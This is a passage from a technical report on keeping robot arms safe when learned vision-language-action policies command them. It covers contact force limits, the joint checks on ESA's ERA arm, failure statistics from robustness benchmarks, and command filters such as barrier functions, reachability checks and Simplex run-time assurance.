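| Thigh | 220 N | 176 Nm | 44 Nm |

The force limit is doubled for the first half second of an impact, except on the face. If a robot traps any other part of the body, it has to reduce the force to the limit for lasting contact within that half second.

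A joint that can hold a 5 kg load at 0.8 m can also press with 196 N at 0.2 m, three times the limit for the face. A fixed torque limit that lets an arm lift useful loads therefore can't protect people close to its joints. Designers have to use a posture-dependent limit, keep people away from the inner part of the arm, or accept a weaker robot.

The specification also limits pressure, because the same force does more harm over a smaller area. For the face, the limit is 110 N/cm², so a contact of 65 N has to spread over at least 0.6 cm². Even ERA's 20 N would far exceed this limit if applied through the tip of a screwdriver. A force sensor can't measure the contact area, so someone has to restrict the shapes of the robot's tools and the objects it picks up.

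ISO has since added the specification's material on contact to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the part of its industrial robot standard that covers complete applications. Both documents are still used as references, and Lambert and colleagues list both. An engineer who has to show compliance should work from the 2025 text, since older guidance often cites only the specification.

### Learned policies that use force

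A policy that receives only camera images has to infer contact from them, and the robot's hand often blocks the view at the moment of contact. The delay between observations makes this worse. Suppose a policy commits to a 1.6-second chunk of actions that moves the commanded position into a surface at 10 cm/s. With an imaginary spring of 500 N/m, the force reaches 80 N by the end of the chunk. With stiff position control and a contact stiffness of 40 N/mm, it passes 65 N after 16 milliseconds. No policy that works in chunks can react in time, so the layer below it has to limit the force.

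Some developers add force readings to the policy's inputs. ForceVLA, a vision-language-action model from 2025, combines images and instructions with measurements of force along three axes and torque about them. In tests on contact tasks, its average success rate was 23.2 percentage points higher than that of comparable models built on π0, an existing vision-language-action model. It succeeded in up to 80% of attempts at tasks such as inserting a plug.

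Other methods let the policy choose how soft the arm should be. Adaptive Compliance Policy, a 2024 method, learns from human demonstrations when and in which direction the arm should give way. A conventional controller then carries out the motion with the chosen stiffness. The arm can be soft in the direction it presses on a surface and stiff in the directions it has to follow a path. In tests that included flipping an object and wiping a vase, Adaptive Compliance Policy reports an improvement of more than 50% over policies that relied on vision and position commands.

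These results are good evidence that force information helps robots finish tasks, but much weaker evidence about safety, because a success rate doesn't measure peak force in the failed attempts. At 80% success, one attempt in five fails, and a plug that misses its socket may press much harder than one that goes in. To judge safety, engineers need the peak force in every attempt, including attempts with a faulty force sensor or a person's hand in the way.

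A policy that chooses the stiffness also influences the force. If it requests 2,000 N/m and a position 10 cm inside a table, the imaginary spring pushes with 200 N. The contact controller can accept both requests and still cap the force at 65 N, as long as the policy can't change the cap. The policy then controls how force is used within a limit set by a simpler program, which engineers can test on its own.

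## Which joint checks still work when a learned policy gives the commands

Suppose an engineer leaves ERA's joints unchanged but replaces the mission plan with a learned policy that supplies the setpoints 20 times a second. The joint electronics run as before, but how much protection each check still provides depends on what it compares.

The torque check compares the motor current with a fixed threshold. It does not use the setpoint, so it works the same way whether the setpoint came from a mission plan, a neural network or any other source. The same is true of fixed limits on a joint's speed and angle.

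However, ERA's joints have no fixed speed limit. Bos and Bosman list the arm's maximum speeds among the operational measures, separately from the joint checks, so people apply the limit when they prepare a motion. If a learned policy takes over the commands, that limit disappears unless someone builds it into the joints or the motor drives.

The tracking error checks compare the joint with its setpoint. If q*(t) is any motion that the motors can follow, however dangerous, the policy can command q_set(t) = q*(t), and then

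|q_set − q| ≈ 0

The tracking checks therefore allow every motion that the joint can carry out accurately. They still detect a joint that does not follow its commands, which is what ERA's designers built them to do.

| Check | Broken joint | Sudden jump in setpoints | Smooth, wrong command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque check | Trips if the current is high | May trip as the motor tries to catch up | No trip until something blocks the arm |
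| Velocity tracking error check | Trips | Usually trips | No trip |
| Position tracking error check | Trips, but later | Trips | No trip |
| Watchdogs | Trip if a processor stops | No trip | No trip |
| Fixed speed limit (not in ERA's joints) | Trips if the joint is too fast | Trips if the joint gets too fast | Trips only if the command is too fast |
| Path deviation check | Trips if there is an approved path | Trips if there is an approved path | Has no approved path to compare with |

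Protection against jumps is useful with a learned policy because one wrong number in an action chunk can put a target far from the joint's current angle. Many robots, however, smooth the policy's output before it reaches the joints. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, real-time chunking, which calculates the next chunk while the current one is running and blends the two where they overlap. Smoothing prevents needless trips where chunks join, but it can also turn a badly wrong target into a smooth motion. If a controller spreads a wrong target half a radian away over one second, the hand of a 0.8 m arm swings at 0.4 m/s with hardly any tracking error.

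The path deviation check loses the most value. On ERA, people prepare the path and can inspect and simulate all of it before the arm moves. A policy has no path beyond the end of its current chunk. If the engineer used each chunk as the planned path, the check would still detect bent limbs or joint errors that add up along the arm. But it would compare the arm with the policy's own output, so a chunk that ends inside a wall would pass. Near a grapple fixture, the camera-based version could detect more, provided that somebody other than the policy chose the destination.

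### A 3,000 kg load moving smoothly into a structure

Bos and Bosman's simulated payload of 3,000 kg shows how little the joints can detect. Suppose the arm is stretched out to 10 m and the shoulder turns at 0.004 radians per second, so the load moves at 4 cm/s. Glare on a camera image makes the policy misjudge the distance to a station module, and it keeps commanding the same speed.

Before contact, none of ERA's checks has a reason to trip:

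- Bringing the load up to speed over 10 seconds takes about 130 Nm at the shoulder, less than half the torque check's 300 Nm threshold. Keeping it moving takes almost nothing.
- Every joint follows its setpoints, so both tracking errors stay small.
- The processors run normally and keep resetting their watchdogs.
- The path deviation check has no approved path.
- The torque-force sensor may be locked to stiffen the hand for transport. If it is unlocked, it measures only the 12 N that accelerates the load.

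A fixed speed limit may not help either. The kinetic energy, including that of the arm itself, is about 2.6 J, within the 4 J that ERA's designers allowed in free motion. It is five times the 0.5 J they allowed close to the station, but a joint has no data on where the station is, so it can't apply the lower limit only there.

A simple model gives an idea of the impact. Treat the arm as rigid, ignore any extra push from the motors, and let the load and the structure together behave like a spring with a stiffness k of 40 N/mm. The peak force is then

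F = v √(k m) = 0.04 × √(40,000 × 3,210) ≈ 450 N

where m is the load plus the arm's equivalent mass at the tip.

| Time after contact | Force on the structure | Speed of the load | Shoulder's lag behind its setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 80 N | 3.9 cm/s | Less than 0.01 milliradians |
| 0.2 s | 290 N | 3.0 cm/s | 0.07 milliradians |
| 0.3 s | 395 N | 2.0 cm/s | 0.2 milliradians |
| 0.45 s | 450 N | 0 | 0.65 milliradians |

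The position tracking error check would probably not trip even at the peak. The lag is smaller than 1 milliradian, the upper bound Cruijssen and colleagues give for backlash and hysteresis in the joint, and the threshold must allow for both. In a real arm the limbs would bend, and the joint would lag even less.

The velocity tracking error check is more likely to respond, but Bos and Bosman do not give its threshold. If the check tripped when the joint had lost half its commanded speed, the force would already be at 87% of its peak. Even if the shoulder then braked with its maximum torque of 650 Nm, the peak force would fall by only about 2%.

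An unlocked torque-force sensor would also understate the force on the structure. It sits between the arm and the load, so in this model it measures only the force that slows the arm. It would read about 30 N when the force on the structure is 450 N. By the time the reading passed ERA's 20 N target, the force on the structure would be about 300 N.

Joint checks become useful again after the impact. If the policy keeps commanding motion into the structure, the setpoint moves 4 cm further ahead of the tip every second, and the joints push harder. The torque check limits the shoulder's steady push to about 30 N at this distance, and the position tracking error check may stop the arm sooner. The much larger impact force came from the load's momentum, which no limit on motor torque can reduce once the load is moving.

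Moving at 1.8 cm/s, roughly the limit for this load close to the station, would have reduced the peak force to 200 N in the same model. Enforcing that speed requires either tracking the structure's position with something other than the policy or moving the arm that slowly everywhere.

Wang and colleagues tested SpaceMind, a system that combines a vision-language model with written skill instructions, by having it direct a wheeled robot on a laboratory floor through 18 runs. In one of the six inspection runs, the robot accepted a command that ended in a collision. The researchers conclude that monitoring has to continue after the robot accepts a command.

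A mission plan with wrong data can also send a load into a structure, but engineers have time to find the error in a plan, as they did in 2023 when ERA's target database did not match the station.

### What "less predictable" means

People often object that learned policies are less predictable than classical control. This can mean several different things, and they call for different remedies.

Randomness is the easiest to deal with. Many vision-language-action models start from random numbers and refine them into an action chunk over several steps, a process called denoising (*MANGO*, 2026). Two runs with the same image and instruction can therefore produce different motions. If the engineer fixes the starting numbers, the same input always gives the same output. The network is then as deterministic as ERA's position controller but no safer, because it also repeats its errors exactly.

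Sensitivity to small changes is harder to remove. A linear controller multiplies the measured error x by a fixed matrix K, so an inaccuracy e in that measurement changes the command by at most ‖K‖‖e‖, which an engineer can calculate before the robot moves. A neural network has a similar bound in principle, but for a large network it is usually too loose to be useful. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports tests in which small deviations in the robot's actions, like those caused by motor calibration errors or actuator delays, led to large failures later in the task. Training with deliberately disturbed actions and images reduced the problem.

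Unfamiliar scenes are a separate problem because the input may have changed a lot. A classical controller can also fail outside the conditions its designers assumed, but they usually wrote down those conditions, such as a maximum payload or temperature range. The limits of a policy's training data are much harder to state, since nobody can easily list which kitchens are similar enough to the training kitchens.

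Even when a policy behaves consistently, it still lacks a specification. An engineer can verify a requirement such as "keep the tip within 5 mm of this path," but not "tidy the table," because many motions would satisfy that instruction and no formula separates them from the ones that would not. *MANGO* uses several AI agents to generate pass/fail criteria for robot tasks automatically, in an attempt to fill part of this gap.

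Classical methods still have the specification problem when the instruction comes in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues describe OrbitTAMP, in which a language model turns an instruction into numerical mission settings and a conventional optimiser plans the trajectory. One model translated 75 of 100 commands exactly. Two rounds of correction by an automatic verifier raised this to 88, and further rounds did not help. Some wrong settings were well formed and could pass the verifier, in which case the optimiser would correctly solve a different problem from the one in the instruction.

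Learned controllers do not always break limits more often than classical ones. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (2026), Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez trained a policy in simulation to dock a small servicing spacecraft within 17 limits, including an approach corridor and a closing-speed limit that depended on distance. They compared it with a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. The classical controller docked every time but broke limits in 33.1% of time steps. The policy docked in 78.7% of attempts, and its overall violation rate was a third of the classical controller's.

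This comparison is a fair warning against assuming that classical control is safe by default. But it favours the policy on limits, because the regulator's cost function could not express some of them, whereas other classical methods can handle such limits directly. The policy still broke limits despite being penalised for this in training, which shows that training does not replace enforced limits.

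### Tests with changed lighting, layout and wording

The most detailed evidence on unfamiliar scenes comes from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study tested ten vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. It then changed one aspect of the tests at a time: the lighting, background, object layout, instruction wording, camera position, arm's starting posture, or image noise.

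*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) later ran the same tests on a newer model, w²VLA, which passes the instruction through a separate planner. The table gives the percentage of tasks that w²VLA and four of Fei and colleagues' models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Lighting | Layout | Wording | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 1.1 |
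| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 15.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 4.3 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 87.0 | 67.3 | 88.6 | 9.8 |

The newer results show progress in handling changes to lighting and wording. Another recent model, π0.5, lost only 0.8 percentage points under changed lighting. Changes to layout and camera position remain difficult, and these matter more for collisions because they determine where the policy locates an object. In the 2025 tests, changing the arm's starting posture also cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 6.6%.

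Fei and colleagues also looked at why some models coped well with new wording, and found it was partly because the models ignored it. When they removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they changed the target, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to keep picking up the original object.

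These success rates are strong evidence that errors can become common after an ordinary change in the scene. They are weak evidence about how violent the errors are, because all the tests took place in simulation and, as with the force-sensing policies, the rates do not measure how hard the arm hit anything when it failed.

Test designs are becoming more demanding. *Colosseum V2* (2026) uses 19 kinds of change, including an instruction from a different task, random English words and no instruction, as well as a condition that applies every change at once.

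### Frequent, repeated and correlated errors

ESA required ERA to survive a second failure "independent from the first". This rule makes sense for equipment whose parts fail rarely and mostly independently, but a learned policy's errors can be frequent and related.

If dangerous events occur λ times an hour, and the check that should stop them is out of action for a fraction p of the time, harm occurs at a rate of about

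r = λ p

A check that is good enough for rare joint faults may not be good enough for a learned policy, which may give dangerous commands much more often than joints fail. To illustrate with hypothetical rates, suppose the check is out of action 0.1% of the time without anyone knowing. If a joint fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, it causes an accident once in 100 million hours. If a policy gives a dangerous command once every ten hours, the same check lets one through every 10,000 hours.

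Frequent errors also change how the engineer should count failures. On ERA, the first failure can be the joint fault and the second the loss of a check, so two suitable checks are enough. If bad commands are part of normal operation, they no longer count as a failure, and the two failures are then the loss of two checks. The robot therefore needs a third check that works against the same bad command. Only checks in the right-hand column of the first table that trip can count towards the three.

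Policy errors are frequent enough on hard tasks to justify this caution. In a 2026 simulation test reported by Wang and colleagues, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra checked and corrected the motions proposed by π0.5. The combination completed 24 of 50 trials, which were drawn mainly from tasks that π0.5 was known to do badly. GPT-6 Astra completed 13 when it commanded the arm directly. A safety case can't assume that the failures were harmless, though most of them may have been.

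A learned policy also repeats its errors, so a restart after a trip can lead straight back to the same trip. If each attempt at a task failed independently with a probability of 20%, three failures in a row would occur 0.8% of the time. But if the policy fails because it misreads the scene, and the scene does not change, the second and third attempts fail as well, and the figure stays close to 20%.

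Wang and colleagues tested two learned grasping policies on a real robot at LunaLab, a laboratory with Moon-like terrain and lighting. The policy trained on widely varied simulated scenes succeeded in 8 of 25 attempts, while the one trained on less varied scenes succeeded in 2 of 25. The second policy also repeated badly placed grasps more often, as one would expect from a consistent misreading of the scene. The exact success rates mean little because there were so few attempts and only one selected policy of each kind.

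The usual remedy of adding a second copy doesn't catch a learned policy's mistakes, because two copies of the same network make the same mistakes when given the same input. Different networks are better, but they can share weaknesses. In Fei and colleagues' tests, UniVLA and another model, Nora, failed 4.8% and 12.1% of the unchanged tasks. If those failures were independent, both models would fail the same task about 0.6% of the time. After the camera moved, a vote between them would have been useless because their failure rates rose to 95.7% and 96.0%. If they faced the same tasks, both must have failed on at least 91.7% of them.

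Failures can also be correlated across a fleet. Joint faults tend to occur in one robot at a time, but a bad software update reaches every robot that installs it. A policy and its check can fail together too, for example if a dirty lens makes the policy misjudge a distance and hides a person from the detector that should slow the arm.

### What a limit can do without predicting the policy

If a limit holds for every possible command, engineers do not have to predict the commands. Once they have shown that a separate circuit keeps an arm's energy below 0.5 J, they do not need to know whether the policy is random, oversensitive or unreliable under a new lamp. The proof concerns a current sensor, a speed sensor, a brake and some mechanics, all of which they can analyse and test.

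Joint checks on energy and force still largely work when a learned policy gives the commands, provided that they share no parts or data with the policy, enough of them remain after failures, and the limit suits whatever the robot might hit. Under those conditions, a bad policy can do no more harm through a single impact or push than the limit allows.

The force limit does not control how often the robot bumps into people. A robot that hits someone's chest at just under the pain threshold stays within its action envelope, whether it is the first time that day or the fiftieth. Policy errors therefore still affect how tolerable the robot is and how often the checks have to work.

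The reply fails when the harm doesn't depend on energy or force from the motors, as when an arm releases a load. If ERA let go of an 8,000 kg payload while moving it at 1 cm/s, the payload would have 0.4 J of kinetic energy, which is below the stricter of ERA's energy limits. But it would drift 36 m in an hour, with nothing to stop it. On Earth, a gripper that opens 1 m above the floor while holding a 5 kg load releases 49 J, all of it from gravity, so no torque or speed limit on the arm applies.

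A force limit cannot prevent an arm from pressing the wrong switch without also preventing it from pressing the right one, because both take only a few newtons. The models that kept picking up alphabet soup after the instruction had changed would apply just as little force if the two containers held drinking water and cleaning fluid, so a force limit would not catch that more dangerous mistake.

Some of these actions can have their own checks. ERA's end effector has switches that report the position of its gripping mechanism, and each of its connectors reports whether it is plugged in. An engineer could use similar signals for an interlock, a circuit that blocks the release command until the load's new mount reports that it has closed. A cover over a dangerous switch gives similar protection without electronics. These measures don't require predicting what the policy will do either, but each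 protects against only one hazard, which somebody has to think of first. A policy that accepts open-ended instructions can reach far more switches, containers and latches than anyone will list.

### Learned control in space so far

Learned controllers have already been used in space, but apparently not on a robot arm. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned policy to control Astrobee, NASA's cube-shaped free-flying robot, inside the International Space Station. In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) say that, to their knowledge, this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space. They trained the policy in simulation with varied target positions and mass distributions. According to the laboratory, training began with a single fixed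 target and gradually became more varied.

Wang and colleagues describe this policy as a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which is tiny compared with a vision-language-action model. Its flight shows that a policy trained in simulation can work in weightlessness, but the flight didn't involve an arm, a heavy load or deliberate contact.

Stanford researchers gave a neural network a more limited role on Astrobee. Mobility Engineering's *Using AI to Control a Robot on the International Space Station* (2026) credits them with the first demonstration that machine-learning-based control can work aboard the station. Their network proposed an initial trajectory, and a conventional optimiser then computed the final one under explicit safety constraints. A poor proposal could slow the optimiser or leave it without a solution, but the proposal did not go directly to the robot's controls.

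The small satellite InnoCube had something closer to an independent limit: a separate monitor that would have stopped its learned controller if the satellite had exceeded set limits. Once a second, the controller sent torque commands to three reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. Wang and colleagues report that the wheels sometimes took up to about 20 seconds to start, a delay that the training model did not include. The monitor never had to intervene, so the flight tested it less than it tested the controller.

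Arms in space still follow older methods. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Canadarm2 and Dextre as supervised and procedure-driven, with people generally stepping in when something unexpected happens. The only orbital arm in Wang and colleagues' summary of flight evidence is the one on Japan's ETS-VII satellite, which used classical control. ARY News' *China space startup successfully demonstrates flexible robotic arm in orbit* reports that a flexible Chinese arm practised refuelling in orbit in 2026 with programmed, ground-controlled and vision-guided movements, and does not describe any of them as learned.

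The next opportunity to test joint checks under a learned policy in orbit may come from an arm on a free-flying robot. Icarus Robotics has built one with two seven-joint arms, called JOY, and plans to send it to the station in 2027. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Робот JOY отработал 22 минуты в невесомости перед отправкой на МКС*, reports that JOY has completed 22 minutes of tests in weightlessness. Until a learned policy controls an arm like this during contact, evidence on how joint checks perform under such a policy has to come from ground robots and simulation.

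## Checking a learned policy's commands before they reach the joints

A learned policy has no approved path to check against, but engineers can still state what the arm must not do, such as turn a joint past its end stop or bring the hand within 5 cm of a wall. A command filter is software between the policy and the joints that predicts whether a command will break one of these constraints, and changes or rejects it if so. The filter can catch some of the smooth but wrong commands that ERA's joint checks let through.

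### Fixed bounds

The simplest filters use numbers that an engineer sets in advance. For each joint, they can limit the setpoint's position, its speed and its change from one command to the next:

- q_min ≤ q_set ≤ q_max
- |v_set| ≤ v_max
- |q_set,new − q_set,old| ≤ Δq_max

With 20 commands a second and a Δq_max of 0.05 radians, the setpoint can't move faster than 1 radian per second. If the policy outputs a wrong target half a radian away, the setpoint takes half a second to get there instead of jumping, which gives the other checks more time.

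When a command breaks a bound, the filter can replace it with the nearest permitted value. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this clamping. Clamping each joint separately can change the direction in which the arm's tip moves. If the policy commands 2 and 1 radians per second at two joints and the limit is 1, clamping gives 1 and 1. Scaling both commands by the same factor gives 1 and 0.5, which keeps the tip moving in the commanded direction.

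The bounds also depend on each other, because a joint that reaches its end stop at full speed has no room left to brake. *Simultaneous Force and Motion Control in Generalised Coordinates* (2026) deals with position and speed limits together by converting both into bounds on the acceleration at each step. If a joint can brake at a rate b, its speed has to satisfy

v ≤ √(2b (q_max − q))

With b = 5 rad/s², the joint may turn at up to 1 radian per second when it is 0.1 radians from the limit, but only up to 0.45 radians per second at 0.02 radians.

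A joint processor can apply these bounds without a camera, but the arm can still hit anything within its permitted range.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function measures how far the robot is from breaking a constraint. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory. The engineer chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a wall, h can be the distance from the tip to the wall minus a safety margin.

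The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α h

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant. When h is large, the robot may approach the wall quickly. When h is zero, it may not get any closer. If the condition always holds, then

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

so a robot that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe set. If a disturbance does push it out, h becomes negative and the same condition forces it to rise again.

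In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays inside a set if h never decreases at the boundary. The newer condition applies everywhere in the set, so the robot slows down as it approaches the boundary and doesn't need to stop abruptly there.

Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter looks for the one closest to what the policy wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

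This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose a policy moves the tip towards a wall at 0.4 m/s and α is 2 per second. Every centimetre the tip advances takes a centimetre off h, so ḣ = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ 2h:

| h | Highest permitted speed | Speed the filter sends |
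|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

The filter does nothing until h has fallen to 20 cm. One second later, h is 2.7 cm and the tip is moving at 5.4 cm/s. If the policy also commands 0.3 m/s parallel to the wall, the filter doesn't change that part, since it doesn't bring the tip closer.

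The value of α determines how late and how hard the arm brakes. The arm starts to slow when h = u/α, with an initial deceleration of αu. With α = 2, it starts braking 20 cm away at 0.8 m/s². With α = 10, it starts 4 cm away at 4 m/s². A higher α interferes less with the task but requires stronger motors and more accurate distance measurements.

To protect more than the tip, the filter needs a constraint for each guarded point on the arm:

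n_iᵀ J_i q̇ ≤ α h_i

Here J_i is the Jacobian for point i, n_i is a unit vector from that point towards the obstacle, and q̇ contains the joint velocities. The quadratic program finds the nearest command that satisfies all the constraints, if there is one.

### Reachability

A state can satisfy every constraint and still make an accident unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. Reachability methods therefore calculate which states the robot and its surroundings could reach next.

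The most general version of this check works out, for every possible state, whether any sequence of commands would keep the robot safe. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of joints grows. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so a grid with only ten values per variable would have 100 trillion points. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that safety filters can be hard to build for systems with many variables and complex dynamics.

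A cheaper method checks just one way out, such as braking. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, use this method for policies that output action chunks:

1. The filter turns the chunk into a trajectory that the arm can follow.
2. It takes the next short piece of the trajectory and adds a braking motion along the same path.
3. It calculates the space that the arm could occupy during both motions, and the space that a person could reach in that time.
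4. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the piece. For tasks that allow contact, an overlap is acceptable if the arm's kinetic energy would be low enough.
5. If the test fails, the arm carries out the last braking motion that passed.

The arm always has a tested way to stop, provided that it had one at the start.

The distance at which an arm must start braking to stop before it touches a person depends mostly on how fast the person is moving. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 0.1 s and 2.5 cm. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 20 cm in that time, plus another 10 cm if the sensor data are 50 ms old. With a sensor error of 2 cm, the arm has to start braking when the hand is still about 35 cm away.

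### The Simplex arrangement

In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller runs the robot until a monitor finds that the robot is about to leave the region where a simple, verified controller can still keep it safe. The simple controller then takes over. *GURU* (2026) traces the arrangement to work by Sha in 2001 and describes its later use in aircraft and spacecraft. Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, which also includes filters that adjust commands without switching controllers.

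Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which the complex controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system needed the aircraft's height above the terrain and a model of the aircraft, but no model of the pilot.

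The same separation is attractive for learned policies. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex partly because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still infeasible. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes. This would save a lot of work on a robot whose policy changes every month.

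However, this benefit depends on the safety mechanism being separate from the policy. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that one common way of certifying such mechanisms breaks this separation.

The simple controller also limits the policy's freedom. If engineers can only prove that it recovers from a small set of states, the monitor has to switch to it early and often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several backup controllers and calculate the states from which the robot can recover in the current conditions. Their design kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate demonstrations was driving.

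Some filters combine Simplex with prediction by simulating the backup controller before they accept a command. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of these filters by the set of states in which each passes the main controller's commands through unchanged.

All of these methods need information about the robot, and most also need information about its surroundings:

| Method | About the robot | About the surroundings |
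|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | Joint ranges, speed limits, braking ability | Nothing |
| Barrier function | How each command moves every guarded part | Position and shape of each obstacle, and its velocity if it moves |
| Reachability with braking | Braking ability, largest tracking error | Highest speed of people and objects, largest sensor error and delay |
| Simplex | A verified backup controller and the states from which it can recover | Whatever affects recovery, such as obstacles or height above ground |

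### Experiments with learned policies

Most of the recent experiments use SafeLIBERO, a version of the simulated LIBERO tasks with an added obstacle near the target or in the arm's way. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 32 scenarios and 1,600 episodes. The paper's filter uses a vision-language model to identify the most dangerous obstacle, locates it with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid around it. A barrier function then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's hand, away from the first.

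Later studies extended this design in different directions:

- Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, update the obstacles 20 times a second. They read the policy's internal attention to find out which object it is reaching for, and treat everything else as an obstacle.
- Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protect the wrist and forearm as well as the hand, and track one moving hazard.
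- Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, cover the whole arm and any object it holds with sample points, and keep all of these out of occupied space.

All four studies filtered commands from π0.5. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision and the percentage in which the robot completed its task. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over four groups of tasks.

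| Study | Setting | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Simulated, still obstacles | 82.9 | 31.1 | 57.8 | 67.5 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulated, still obstacles | 76.9 | 8.8 | 49.1 | 55.5 |
| Park and colleagues | Simulated, moving obstacles | 76.3 | 26.9 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Simulated, mostly moving hazards | 65.6 | 27.3 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
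| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Real arm, 16 episodes each | 69 | 19 | 81 | 69 |

The filters prevent most collisions and, on average, reduce task success only slightly. In the first two studies, success rose. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides or blocks the target.

Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced success more in some groups of tasks than it did on average. In the group that varies the target object, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. They also tested Hu and colleagues' filter under the same conditions, and it completed more tasks overall (68.1%) but had three times as many collisions. The two filters completed about the same share of tasks without a collision. When Wilkinson and colleagues' filter left out the held object, its collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%, so a filter for a robot that carries objects has to account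 for them too.

A collision in these tests can be very mild. Agarwal and Raghunathan count an episode as a collision if the hazard moves more than 1 mm from where it should be. With still obstacles, the median displacement fell from 148 mm without the filter to 33 mm in the collisions that still occurred with it. None of the four studies reports contact force or energy, so their collision rates can't show whether the robot would have stayed within a limit for contact with people.

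Römer and colleagues came closer to that question by testing their braking filter on a real Franka arm in three tasks: sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. The energy limits were 0.265 J for a hand that could move away, 0.014 J for a trapped hand and 0.001 J for an eye. For the measured feeding trials, they used a printed face with a cut-out mouth.

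Without the filter, the robot broke the safety constraints 56% of the time, and at some point in every run. With it, the team recorded no violations. The average success rate was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. A violation is a moment when harmful contact was possible, so these results don't mean that the unfiltered robot injured anyone. Counting violations is still a much more demanding measure than checking whether a bottle moved.

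Work aimed at space is less advanced. *Risk-Guided Diffusion* (2025) added a physics-based collision check to a learned navigation policy and tested it at the Mars Yard of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The check cut safety violations by up to a factor of four, but the paper reports a modest gain over a basic safety filter. The test involved driving across terrain and did not include a robot arm.

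### Building the limits into the policy

Engineers can also train the policy to respect the limits. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the approach used by SafeVLA, which gives the policy a reward r for progress and a cost c for each kind of unsafe event:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

E is the average over many episodes, γ is a factor slightly below 1 that gives later events less weight, and d is the permitted cost. Since the limit applies to an average, it allows individual violations. If a collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, the policy may collide about once in 100 episodes. The average covers only the scenes used in training.

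Newer methods reduce the violations further. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate which states are still recoverable. The policy works on its task in those states and learns to back away as it nears unrecoverable ones. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points over SafeVLA. *SafeDojo* (2026) lets the policy practise without real collisions, inside a learned video model that predicts collision risk.

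Another option is to apply the constraints while the policy generates its action chunk. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) does this with barrier functions and reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success on SafeLIBERO. This lets the policy plan a route around an obstacle several steps in advance, while an ordinary filter corrects one command at a time.

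These methods make dangerous commands rarer, so the filters and joint checks have to act less often, but they don't replace an independent limit.

### How filters fail

#### The filter has the wrong obstacle

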